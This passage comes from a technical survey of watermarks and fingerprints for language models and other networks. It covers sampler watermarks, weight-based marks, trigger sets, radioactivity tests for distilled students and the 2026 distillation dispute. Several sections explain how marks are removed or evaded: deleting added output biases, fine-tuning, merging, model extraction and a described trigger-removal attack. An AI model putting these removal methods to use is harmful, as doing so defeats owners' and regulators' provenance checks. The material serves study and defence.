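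They tested this setting on about 500 texts of 200 tokens each, written by a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the texts it missed were predictable, often because the model was reciting something it had memorised. When they left out the most predictable quarter of the texts, the detector caught all the rest.

Removing the mark from a long text takes a lot of editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a stricter version in which the sampler never picks a red word. Changing one word can turn both that word and the next one red, because the next word's list depends on the changed word. An editor who knows the rule and changes 200 words of a 1,000-word text can therefore make at most 400 words red. At least 600 words stay green, which still gives a z-score of at least 6.3.

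The false-alarm rate of one in 30,000 is correct only if the words behave like independent coin tosses, and they don't, for two reasons. A person who keeps writing "Barack Obama" gets the same colour for "Obama" each time, so the detector should count each pair of words only once. The lists also have a fixed size, which makes the colours of different words slightly dependent on each other. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that with fixed-size lists the z-score gives more false alarms than the formula predicts. If each word's colour is drawn separately, the detector can use an exact test.

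False alarms add up when a platform scans many documents. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million documents, of which one in 1,000 carries the mark. A detector that catches 90% of the marked documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would produce about 900 correct flags and 999 wrong ones. If it wrongly flagged one in 30,000 unmarked documents instead, it would produce about 33 wrong flags.

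The green list is a zero-bit mark, according to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), but other schemes write a message into the text that can identify a user or session. Phan and colleagues warn that accepting many keys makes ordinary text more likely to match one of them by chance.

### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text has marked text from the company's Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermark, Explained* (2026). SynthID-Text uses a knockout tournament instead of the bonus. The sampler draws several candidate words using the model's own probabilities and pairs them off. In each round, a secret key and the last few words determine each candidate's score, and the higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances.

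If each score is 0 or 1 with equal probability, an ordinary word scores 1 half the time, but the winner of a match between two different words scores 1 three-quarters of the time. The detector checks for this excess of high scores. The scores change with the preceding words, so in the standard mode no word becomes more likely on average, whereas a green-list bonus makes unlikely words more common. According to Nature Asia, a second mode makes the mark stronger but lowers quality somewhat. The sampler leaves a word unmarked if the few words before it also came before an earlier word.

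Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the mark shows only that Claude was probably involved in a text, including by translating or heavily editing it, and does not indicate ownership. The mark is weak in short passages, proofread text and most code, where the sampler has few free choices. Anthropic offers the detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

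People without the key have trouble confirming that the mark exists. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried a published test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. The test asks the model to repeat a phrase containing a number and then choose one of four fruits. If the model is watermarked, its choices should lean the same way each time a given number is used, because the key makes the preferred word depend on the words before it.

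Ten versions of this test found nothing. A redesigned version found a large shift in Fable and almost none in two Claude models that were presumably unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some numbers than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. Qwen3-8B, an unmarked model from another company, showed a shift as large as Fable's. Outsiders therefore still depend largely on the provider's detector.

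Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format. Since 2 December 2026, this requirement has also covered systems that were on the market before August, under the timetable in Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The requirement applies to content, so complying with it does not prove who owns a model.

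### Why a stolen model can write unmarked text

The green list and the tournament are part of the sampler, and the weights contain neither. Anyone who copies the weights can therefore generate unmarked text with an ordinary sampler, which takes a few lines of code. Phan and colleagues state that all marks of this type require control of the software that generates the text.

Anthropic says that text from six older Claude models may not reliably carry the mark if a customer changes the temperature, which controls how often the sampler picks less likely words, or either of two related settings.

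A mark added by the sampler does little against someone who steals the weights, because the stolen copy produces unmarked text. The mark can matter if a thief trains a new model on marked text from the official service, since the new model may pick up the pattern. To mark a stolen copy's text, the developer must build a preference for certain words into the weights.

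## Weight changes that can be detected in generated text

An owner can change a model's weights so that it prefers certain words. Copies of the weights carry this preference, and the owner can look for it in the text they generate. The mark is stored in the weights, like an ownership signature, but a verifier can check it from outputs, as with a green-list watermark. Where a mark is stored therefore doesn't determine what a verifier must see to check it.

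### Noise on the output biases

A language model's last layer can add a bias to each token's score, and that bias is the same in every context. Raising one token's bias by 0.5 multiplies its odds relative to an unchanged token by e^0.5, or about 1.65, in every text the model writes.

In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), the owner marks the model by drawing one random number per token from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation ε and adding it to that token's bias. The owner keeps the list of random numbers, Δ, as the key, which works with two detectors.

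The first needs the suspect model's biases, c, and the original ones, w\*. It computes

(c − w\*) · Δ,

which means multiplying each token's change in bias by the key's number for that token and adding up the products. In an exact copy the change is Δ itself, so the sum is about ε²n for a vocabulary of n tokens. With 50,000 tokens and ε = 0.5, that is 12,500. For an unrelated model, positive and negative products roughly cancel. The verifier accepts the model if the sum exceeds a fixed fraction of ε²n and the suspect's biases lie within a set distance of the marked ones.

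The second detector needs only a text and the key. It adds up the key's numbers for the tokens in the text, counting each distinct token once. Suppose the key holds −0.1 for "the", 0.6 for "grey", −0.2 for "sky" and 0.4 for "rain". The text "the grey sky the grey rain" then scores −0.1 + 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. Tokens with raised biases turn up more often in marked text, so the total for marked text tends to be positive. Christ and colleagues prove that this total approximates the sum from the first detector.

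If the model always had many equally likely tokens to choose from, each distinct token would add about ε² to the score on average. At ε = 0.5, a marked text with 100 distinct tokens would score about 25, while an unmarked one would score 0 with a standard deviation of 5. The model has less choice in real text, so the gap is smaller.

### Why random changes don't remove it

Adding the mark moves the list of biases by a distance of about ε√n. The theorem of Christ and colleagues states that an attacker who doesn't know the original biases must move them by at least the order of

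εn / √(log n)

to make the first detector fail. This is larger than the owner's change by a factor of √n / √(log n), or roughly 60 for 50,000 tokens if constant factors are ignored.

The proof depends on the attacker not knowing which direction removes the mark. Let v be the step from the marked biases back to the original ones, and u the step the attacker takes. The first detector then gives ‖v‖² − u·v. An attacker who knew v could evade detection by moving along it, and would need to go only half its length if the threshold were ε²n/2. For an attacker who doesn't know v, u·v is random, with mean zero and standard deviation ε‖u‖.

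In the example, this attacker has to lower the reading from 12,500 to 6,250. To have even a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the attacker needs a step about 4,000 long, compared with the owner's 112. A typical bias would then change by 18 instead of 0.5. A change of 18 multiplies a token's odds by about 66 million, so the model would no longer write usable text.

Christ and colleagues tested the text detector on two open models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, which wrote stories, essays and code of up to 300 tokens. At false alarm rates of 1% and 5%, the detector caught at least 80% of the smaller model's responses once ε reached 0.5. A detector that only counted tokens with positive key values, similar to a green-list detector, caught significantly fewer.

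The simulated attack added more random noise to the biases of the larger model. Another language model graded the text out of 100, and unmarked text scored about 60.

| Attacker's noise | Result |
|---|---|
| Same size as the owner's | Detection stayed above 80% for ε of at least 0.6 |
| Twice the size | Quality reached zero at ε = 1, with detection still at least 50% |
| Five times the size | Quality was close to zero for ε of at least 0.6 |

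Detection failed under heavy noise partly because the damaged models produced repetitive text, which left few distinct tokens to add up. The noise would hardly have affected the first detector. At ε = 0.5, its reading after the strongest attack would still be about 12,500, give or take 300.

### What the proof assumes about the attacker

The theorem covers attacks that add random noise, so these tests provide little evidence about an attacker who knows more. It assumes that the attacker's beliefs about the original biases form a bell curve centred on the marked ones, so every direction is an equally good guess. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, point out that no prominent open model has biases in its output layer. The owner has to add them, so the attacker knows that the original values were all zero and can delete the added biases to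 recover the unmarked model.

An attacker with partial knowledge of the original biases can also weaken the mark. If a model had its own output biases, centred on zero and as widely spread as the noise, the attacker's best estimate of each original bias would be half the marked one. Switching to those estimates would halve the first detector's reading without adding any noise. An attacker may also learn the key from the generated text. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) compares the scheme to a fixed green list, which attackers can reverse-engineer because it favours the same tokens in every context.

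The theorem and the certificates that some signature schemes offer against removal also measure damage by distance in weight space, which can be large even when the model's behavior doesn't change. Adding 100 to every bias leaves all the model's probabilities unchanged, because only differences between scores matter. But in the example it moves the biases by more than 22,000, and the first detector rejects the model as too far from the marked one. A verifier could fix this by subtracting the average bias before comparing. The text detector isn't affected.

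The proof for the text detector also assumes that the attacker changes only the output biases. Christ and colleagues argue that an attacker who altered other weights could use the result to learn an equivalent change to the biases, but they leave the formal extension to future work. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the assumption by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B with LoRA, which doesn't change the output biases. After 2,500 steps on web text, detection had fallen from 98% to 62%, apparently because the other layers had learned to compensate for the biases.

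The proof also requires long, varied text. With ε = 0.3, its upper bound on the missed-detection rate is exp(−0.3⁴T) for T distinct tokens, which is 36% at T = 125. Most responses in the experiments had fewer than 100 tokens.

### GaussMark

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) adds noise to weights the model already has, usually one matrix in one feed-forward layer, so there is no extra part for an attacker to delete. But a weight in the middle of the network doesn't correspond to a particular token, so the detector must first work out how each marked weight affects the text.

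It does so with the gradient, which lists how quickly the text's log-probability would rise if each weight increased slightly. If the text came from a model whose weights had moved by the key, ξ, the gradient should tend to point in the same direction as ξ. The test statistic measures the agreement:

ψ = ξ · g / (σ‖g‖)

Here g is the gradient of the text's log-probability under the original model, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the owner marked four weights with σ = 0.02 and the key ξ = (0.02, −0.01, 0.03, −0.02). A text with the gradient (3, 1, 4, −2) gives ξ · g = 0.21 and ‖g‖ = 5.48, so ψ = 1.92. A text with the gradient (−1, 2, 1, 3) gives ψ = −0.90.

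For any text written without the key, whether by a person or a model, ψ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One such text in 100 scores above 2.33, and about one in 36 reaches 1.92. The random key of 2017 is reliable for the same reason, and both methods require the owner to draw the key without reference to the evidence. The guarantee is exact, whereas the green-list formula treats words as independent coin tosses.

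Block and colleagues call detection "white-box" because it requires access to a model's weights, but these are the owner's own weights. The detector needs the text, the key and an unmarked reference model, but not the suspect model's weights, so this is black-box verification in the sense used for the other schemes.

| Scheme | Where the mark is | Needed from the suspect | Needed from the owner |
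|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 signature | weights of one layer | weights | key |
| Output biases, first detector | output biases | output biases | key and original biases |
| Output biases, second detector | output biases | text | key |
| GaussMark | one feed-forward matrix | text | key and original model |
| Green list | sampler | text | secret rule |

Block and colleagues marked Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-Mini. On school mathematics problems, Llama scored 61.1% with the mark and 63.0% without it, Mistral 43.2% and 42.9%, and Phi 85.5% and 84.2%, each with a standard error of about one point. GPT-4o, used as a judge, chose the marked Llama's answers 45% of the time, just below the 46% to 54% range for comparisons of the unmarked model with itself. These results are somewhat favourable because the researchers chose the layer and noise level by checking that scores like these did not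 fall much.

These marks are harder to detect than marks added by a sampler, and detection rates vary. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, Gloaguen and colleagues detected 99% of 200-token texts from a marked Llama-2-7B. Bakshi and colleagues detected 64% and 40% for two models on one set of prompts, and the 64% figure varied by 28 points between runs. They attribute such results to the difficulty of choosing the right weights and noise level for each model. Phi-3.5-Mini was the hardest of the three original models to mark because its answers are more predictable.

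The formula for ψ also uses the prompt, which a verifier rarely has. In tests by Block and colleagues, corrupting or removing the prompt made little difference to detection beyond the effect of having less text. Detection took under a second for 1,000 tokens.

### Training the model towards a stronger mark

An owner could make GaussMark easier to detect by adding more noise, but this damages the text. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) shows that the expected shift in the model's outputs is at most proportional to σ²d, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d is the number of marked weights, and that detection improves as σ and d increase. The paper's version of GaussMark already used noise about as large as the marked matrix in the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B.

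MarkTune starts with about 60% of that noise and then trains the model. For each prompt the model writes eight continuations, and training makes the ones with higher values of ψ more likely. A second term in the training objective keeps the model good at predicting text written by people. Penalising distance from the original model instead, as is usual in this kind of training, gave no improvement over GaussMark at equal quality. That penalty works against the mark, which has to move the model away from the original.

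The table shows the share of 200-token texts detected at a false-alarm rate of 1%, with 500 prompts per test. The detectors didn't have access to the prompts.

| Model and task | GaussMark | MarkTune | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, news | 78.8% | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, answering questions | 73.4% | 94.2% | 94.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, news | 71.2% | 98.2% | 99.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, answering questions | 62.2% | 93.0% | 98.8% |

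Neither method changed quality much. Llama-2-7B's perplexity on the news task was 6.55 without a mark, 6.78 with GaussMark and 6.75 with MarkTune. MarkTune's training took about 8 hours for Qwen3-4B and 13.5 for Llama-2-7B on four high-end graphics processors. An owner would have to repeat it for every new key, while GaussMark only needs a new draw of random numbers.

MarkTune's larger gain over GaussMark is in resistance to rewording. After a program had paraphrased the Llama-2-7B news texts, GaussMark detected 24% of them and MarkTune 84%. After translation into French and back, GaussMark detected 44% and MarkTune 83%. MarkTune's detection rate fell to 27% after stronger paraphrasing and to 8% after half the words were deleted, though deleting that many words also ruins the text.

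### When someone changes the model

A thief or an ordinary user can also change the weights before generating any text. Gloaguen and colleagues applied common changes to marked copies of Llama-2-7B and generated 100 texts after each one. They included a third marking method, which trains a model to imitate one that uses a green list until it produces the pattern without a special sampler. The table gives the share of texts detected at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

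| Change to the model | Output biases | GaussMark | Trained on a green list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Equal merge with the original | 93% | 68% | 50% |
| LoRA on web text, 500 steps | 94% | 86% | 76% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 24% | 48% | 35% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 23% | 29% | 22% |
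| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 51% | 66% | 55% |

The fine-tuned models still wrote fluent text, so a thief could weaken the mark this way with little more than some training. The column for output biases makes that mark look harder to remove than it is, because it leaves out the simpler attack of deleting the biases.

Later schemes have slowed the loss of the mark under further training but not prevented it. MarkTune's mark decayed no faster than GaussMark's over 1,500 steps of LoRA training and remained stronger because it started stronger, but this doesn't show how it would hold up under full fine-tuning. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports that after 1,500 steps on mathematics data, its mark was detectable in 17% of texts, compared with at most 8% for the alternatives, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) states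 that no earlier work had directly improved resistance to merging.

### From marked text to a copied model

A high score shows that the text depends on the key, and the simplest explanation is that the marked model wrote it. Block and colleagues say they aim to "watermark the generated text instead of the model itself". If the owner has published the weights, anyone can produce marked text with them, so a high score doesn't show theft. If the owner has kept both the model and its outputs private, marked text from a stranger's service is strong evidence of a leak.

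Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked model to imitate the outputs of a model marked with MarkTune, and the imitating model's text carried most of the detectable signal. A service whose text passes the test may therefore run a model that contains none of the owner's weights. The test is better at showing which customer's copy leaked, if each copy has its own key. When Zhao and colleagues checked text made with one key against other, independently drawn keys, matches occurred at about the expected false-alarm rate.

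To show that someone copied the weights, the owner needs access to the suspect model's weights. The same noise is then a zero-bit signature. The owner can subtract the original matrix from the suspect's and compare the difference with the key, as the first detector for output biases does. The matrix that Zhao and colleagues marked in Llama-2-7B has about 45 million weights. Even if later training had moved those weights as far as the noise did, in an unrelated direction, the score would be about 4,700 standard deviations above an unrelated model's. A 200-token text usually scores only a few standard deviations above unmarked text. The comparison requires the suspect's neurons to be in their original order.

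Both checks depend on the owner keeping the original weights private. Anyone who has them can subtract them from the marked model's weights to get the key, so these marks are unsuitable for a model already released unmarked. OpenStamp, which Bakshi and colleagues designed so that the favoured tokens change with the context, has the same limitation. Its detector compares a text's probability under the marked and original models, and caught at least 99% of marked texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But unmarked texts from different sources typically get different scores, so the owner has to measure the false-alarm rate on sample texts, whereas GaussMark's can be calculated in advance.

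## Which kinds of theft each mark can show

Which mark helps the owner depends on what the thief took and on what the owner and a judge can inspect afterwards. Copying a weights file also copies any signature in it, but someone who buys a million answers from the model gets none of its weights, and so no signature stored in them.

### What each mark assumes

Researchers call a set of assumptions about the attacker a threat model. These are the usual ones for each kind of mark.

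| | Weight or mask signature | Trigger set | Generated-content watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief holds | the weights file | the weights file, or only query access | generated text, or query access |
| What the thief knows | neither the scheme nor the key | perhaps that a mark exists, but not the secret inputs | perhaps that a mark exists, but not the key |
| What the thief can afford | much less than training a new model | fine-tuning on a little data | buying answers and training on them |
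| What the owner can inspect | the suspect's weights | answers to chosen questions | the text, or many answers from the suspect |
| What the judge must compel | access to the weights | nothing, if the service is public | nothing, if the text is public |
| What the judge must trust | that the key is older than the dispute, and that the suspect really uses these weights | that the triggers are older than the dispute | the owner's key and detector |

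The first column assumes the thief described by Yan and colleagues. This thief can't accept a clear loss of performance, would rather not need training data, and doesn't know how the owner embeds or reads the signature. The last assumption is the weakest, because most schemes are public and the owner has to reveal the method at the first verification, so a cautious owner should rely only on the secrecy of the key.

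For trigger sets, *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues) describes a game between owner and thief. The owner marks a model and deposits the trigger inputs on a trusted platform with a time stamp. The thief copies the model, either by downloading the weights or by training a new model on the original's answers, tries to remove the mark with a small amount of data, and opens a competing service. The owner then queries that service and wins if the mark shows up, provided the check doesn't also flag innocent models.

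Wu and colleagues also allow the suspect service to change its settings, add hidden instructions or reformat its answers. They still assume the service answers ordinary questions and hasn't seen the secret ones.

If a judge asks for the weights, the suspect could hand over a different model from the one behind its service. An expert can check for this by giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers.

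### Five cases

| Case | Weight or mask signature | Trigger set | Generated-content watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked weights file posted online | yes | yes | only if the weights carry the mark |
| Licensee redistributes a fine-tuned copy | yes, and it identifies the licensee if each copy differs | yes, on the same condition | only if the weights carry the mark |
| Stolen copy behind a paid interface | only once somebody obtains the weights | yes | only if the weights carry the mark |
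| Student distilled from outputs | no | rarely, unless the owner designed it for this | often, if enough of the training text was marked |
| Text reposted without its source | no | no | yes, but it identifies the model and not the person |

In the first three cases, the thief runs the model and chooses the sampler, so a watermark applied during sampling, such as a green list or a SynthID-Text tournament, disappears. A mark in the weights, such as GaussMark, remains in the copy's text, though full fine-tuning weakens it.

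An owner can trace a leaked model to a licensee only if each licensee's copy has a different mark. *EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses triggers as these marks in models that several organisations train together without pooling their data. A central server sends every participant the current model in each round, so any of them could leak it. The server trains one trigger word by adjusting only the numbers that represent it, 4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B. It then copies those numbers onto a different word for each participant.

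To trace a leak, the owner tries every participant's word on the suspect service to see which one produces the prearranged answer. This worked in nearly 100% of cases, but the researchers assume that participants don't collude, because two who compared their copies could find the words whose numbers differ. A match also shows only whose copy leaked, and that participant may be honest, since a hacker could have stolen the copy.

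Generated-content watermarks suit the last case best, but the evidence they provide is limited. According to Anthropic, Claude's watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation. If a news site copies a blogger's Claude-written article without credit, both versions carry the same mark, so it can't show who copied from whom.

### Why a signature doesn't reach a distilled student

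In distillation, a developer sends questions to one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, on the answers. The student starts from its own weights, and training moves them towards values that reproduce the answers. Many different sets of weights can do this, and nothing in the answers steers training towards the teacher's weights.

When a scheme stores a message in the order of a model's neurons, an owner can give two customers copies that compute the same outputs but hold different messages. Distilling either copy produces the same training data, so the student model cannot carry the message. A signature of the 2017 kind changes the outputs slightly, but not in a way that pushes a student's weights towards the key, so about half the bits read from the student will be wrong. Hiding a signature better from ordinary users also leaves less of it for a student to learn.

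Ding and colleagues recovered signature bits after distillation, but only from students that kept the teacher's internal representations. For most students, a missing signature is not evidence for or against distillation.

Yan and colleagues treat distillation as a demanding way for a thief who already has the weights to escape the mark, because it takes a lot of computation and usually a suitable dataset. For someone with only query access, the alternative to distillation is to build a comparable model without the teacher's help, which can take far more resources.

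### Radioactive text

Watermarked text can leave a trace in a model that trains on it. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect "radioactivity", a term borrowed from earlier work on images. The researchers had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers with a green-list watermark. They then fine-tuned an older model, Llama-1-7B, on datasets of the same size with different shares of marked text.

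The ordinary detector finds little evidence of the watermark in such a student's writing. Each green list in this experiment depended on the two preceding tokens, so the student could learn a preference only for combinations it had seen in training. Sander and colleagues therefore feed the student text from the marked teacher, record which token the student predicts next at each position, and count how many of these predictions are green.

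The test can detect a tiny effect on each prediction because it combines so many predictions. A quarter of the vocabulary was green, so a student that had never seen marked text would predict a green token 25% of the time. Over 225,000 predictions, the number they used, it would predict 56,250 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 205. A student that reached 25.5% would predict 1,125 more, or 5.5 standard deviations above the average, which would occur by chance about once in 50 million tries.

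The test becomes stronger if the owner has the student's weights, or a record of the answers the suspect collected.

| Access to the student | Record of the suspect's answers | Share of training text marked | Chance of such a result without marked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | yes | 1% | below 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Outputs only | yes | 1% | below 1 in 10¹⁰ |
| Weights | no | 5% | below 1 in 100,000 |
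| Outputs only | no | 10% | below 1 in 100,000 |

These odds depend on counting tokens carefully. The prompts used in the output test contain marked text, and a model may repeat phrases from its prompt. When Sander and colleagues didn't correct for this, the test flagged models that had never trained on marked text, with odds below 1 in 10³⁰. Counting each combination of tokens once, and ignoring any that already appeared in the prompt, corrects the error. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes another source of false positives. If the marking process doesn't favour green words one token at a time, a model that never trained on marked text but has similar language patterns to the teacher's will predict too many green words.

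A thief can weaken the trace without knowing the key by fine-tuning the student again on text written by people. For a student trained on 10% marked text, this raised the odds of so strong a trace appearing by chance from 1 in 10¹⁵ to 1 in 10⁸. The owner's choice of watermark has a larger effect. When all the training text was marked and the owner could see only the student's outputs, the odds were about 1 in 10⁴⁴ if the green list depended on one preceding token and 1 in 25 if it depended on four.

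Students can also learn other kinds of text watermark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that students trained to imitate a watermarked teacher learned three kinds, but lost the ability to produce them after fine-tuning on normal text. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that three watermarks, including SynthID-Text, carried over to a student in tests that needed open access to the student.

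### Detecting a student from its answers

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) tests for the trace when the owner can only query the suspect model. The test compares the suspect's answers with text the teacher generated under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that were never used to mark the teacher's public answers.

For each set of texts, the test computes how the weights of a small, fixed model would have to change to make those texts more likely. These changes form a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction. Most of the direction reflects the subject of the texts, such as mathematics, so the test removes the 100 directions in which unmarked models differ most. It then ranks the real key and 999 decoys by how closely each key's direction matches the suspect's. By luck alone, the real key would have a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first and a one in 200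 chance of ranking in the top five.

They trained 1,200 student models of 24 designs on mathematical solutions from a marked teacher with 14 billion parameters, and repeated this for watermarks that depend on different numbers of preceding tokens. The table compares the share of students detected at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with the share detected by Sander and colleagues' output test.

| Preceding tokens the watermark depends on | New test | Older test |
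|---|---|---|
| One | 79% | 29% |
| Three | 45% | 1.3% |

The older test may have done badly here partly because each student was trained on only 1,900 marked solutions. Most of the students that the new test missed had failed to learn the mathematics, so a thief would have little reason to sell them.

The owner has to guess which subject the student was trained on. With questions about code, the new test caught 4% of students trained in mathematics at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With general chat it caught 1%, no better than chance. Detection was also at chance when at most 10% of the training text was marked, but exceeded 90% when 75% was marked.

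A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 is high for an accusation of theft, because an owner who tested 1,000 innocent models would expect to accuse one of them. Even a correct result shows only that the student trained on marked text. The student's developer may have bought the answers in breach of the teacher's terms, or collected them from public web pages where users had posted them. The new test would probably miss a small share of marked text collected by accident, but the more sensitive tests in the earlier table could detect it, so their results need more careful interpretation.

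Radioactivity can occur without training on text from the owner's model. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the student trained only on scores that the owner's model gave to the student's answers, yet it still acquired a detectable mark in the form of its answers and the way it solved problems. The mark remained detectable after further training, though targeted removal reduced it more than further training did.

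### Extracting a model, then stripping its mark

A trigger set usually doesn't carry over to a student, because the thief never happens to query the model with the secret triggers and the student never sees the odd answers. Some schemes address this by training the network to process its triggers much like ordinary inputs, which researchers call entanglement. A student that learns the ordinary task then tends to learn the triggers too.

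Xiao and colleagues tested four trigger schemes on CIFAR-10. They gave the thief 25,000 queries to train a copy, which is called model extraction. They also developed a removal attack and tried it on the marked networks themselves. The table shows the share of triggers that produced the prearranged answer.

| Scheme | Unmarked network | Marked network | Extracted copy | Marked network after removal |
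|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | 17.5% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 8.8% |
| MEA-Defender | 1.0% | 96.5% | 99.2% | 7.6% |
| Blend | 1.5% | 99.9% | 43.0% | 9.8% |
| MBW | 10.0% | 100% | 10.0% | 4.0% |

The two schemes that survived extraction almost intact lowered the accuracy of the owner's model, EWE from 93.55% to 91.98% and MEA-Defender to 85.93%.

These schemes make triggers by adding something to an ordinary picture and giving the result a wrong label, and the removal attack exploits this. The network has to separate the altered pictures from the originals, so the attacker disturbs its behavior in the region around ordinary pictures. The attacker heavily distorts some ordinary pictures, gives them random labels and fine-tunes the network on both these and undistorted pictures, while pushing the network's last layer away from its earlier values. The attack needed 5% of the training data and lowered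 EWE's accuracy by about half a point.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the attack pushed every scheme's match rate below that of an unmarked network, but their figures support this only for EWE and MBW. For MEA-Defender, an owner with 1,000 triggers would still get about 76 matches, compared with about 10 from an innocent network. That difference is too large to be luck, but a judge may find it much less convincing than a 99% match rate.

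Their own scheme trains the network to give one label to pictures from many categories outside its task, instead of relabelling altered pictures. The owner then checks whether a suspect network still groups these pictures together, either under that label or under a second one to which the group tends to move. On CIFAR-10, the share grouped this way was 94% after extraction and 79% after extraction and attempted removal of the mark, compared with 12% for an unmarked network. The weakest result across five tasks was 65%, although the paper's summary gives the minimum as 70.15%. All five tasks involved classifying pictures, texts or spoken commands, so the result may not carry over to models that write text.

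### The 2026 distillation dispute

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks in February 2026, according to Lawfare. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese labs and Claude, made through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A White House memo followed in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, they allege that the Chinese government probably knew. They also describe a grey market of proxies, called transfer stations, that get around regional restrictions and make customers hard to trace.

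China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the allegations were groundless and had no legal basis. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. In November, a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), which also notes that distillation isn't illegal and is common elsewhere.

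The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to its scale and to breaches of the companies' terms of use. They also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until the end of September 2025.

The dispute is about answers, so a signature in an American model's weights would not settle it. Account records can show who bought the answers, but not what the buyer did with them. A radioactivity test could help show that, since it examines the student model. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have published the weights of several models, so an owner could run the stronger tests on those models without a court order.

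Timing limits what such a test could find. Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026, and a student model can't have picked it up from Claude text that predates the watermark. Google has marked Gemini text since 2024, and the agencies' lists include several Gemini models. Google could look for its mark in the accused companies' models if the answers those companies collected were marked.

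The agencies' three immediate recommendations are to watch for suspicious accounts, give suspected distillers less useful answers, and share intelligence. These measures could make distillation harder, but they wouldn't prove what a finished model was trained on.

### Query first, then inspect the weights

When a stolen weights file is behind a paid interface, the owner can first query the service and then seek the weights through law enforcement, as Yan and colleagues describe. Hybrid schemes support both steps by putting a trigger set and a signature in the same model. Enough trigger matches justify requesting the weights, and an expert then extracts the signature.

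The inspection can also distinguish someone running a stolen copy from a reseller that forwards questions to the official service. The reseller passes the trigger check but has no stolen weights to hand over. If each customer's copy has its own signature, the expert can identify which copy leaked.

The procedure depends on the weaker mark, though. A thief who removes the trigger set but leaves the signature intact may never face an inspection, because the owner has no evidence to support a demand for one.

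Sometimes nobody can compel an inspection, because the thief is anonymous or operates in a country whose authorities won't cooperate. Zhao and colleagues, who designed EmbTracker, think it is often unrealistic to assume access to the weights. The owner can still publish the query results or cancel the suspect's accounts. The suspect may also choose to open its records, as Upstage did in January 2026. A court that has authority over the suspect but can't obtain the model may be able to hold a refusal to cooperate against the suspect.

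Access to the weights also matters in distillation cases, where there is no signature to read. Chang and colleagues trained some of their student models further on unmarked reasoning text. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their new output test then detected 1% of these students, the older output test detected 15%, and a test on the weights detected 82%. The 82% applies only if the owner knows exactly which of the teacher's answers the student trained on.

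## Removing a signature from stolen weights

A thief who holds the weights can change any of them, but some changes are far less practical than others. Yan and colleagues consider four factors: how much accuracy the model loses, how much computing time the thief needs for training, whether the thief needs data similar to the owner's, and whether the thief needs to know how the owner embedded the signature. The table follows their account.

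| Attack | Accuracy lost | Training | Data | Knowledge of the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | a lot, if the signature is to disappear | none | none | none |
| Fine-tuning | some, unless the thief has good data | some | yes | none |
| Overwriting | some | some | yes | the method and the marked layer |
| Distillation | some, unless the thief has good data | a lot | usually | none |
| Equivalent rewrite | none | none | none | none |

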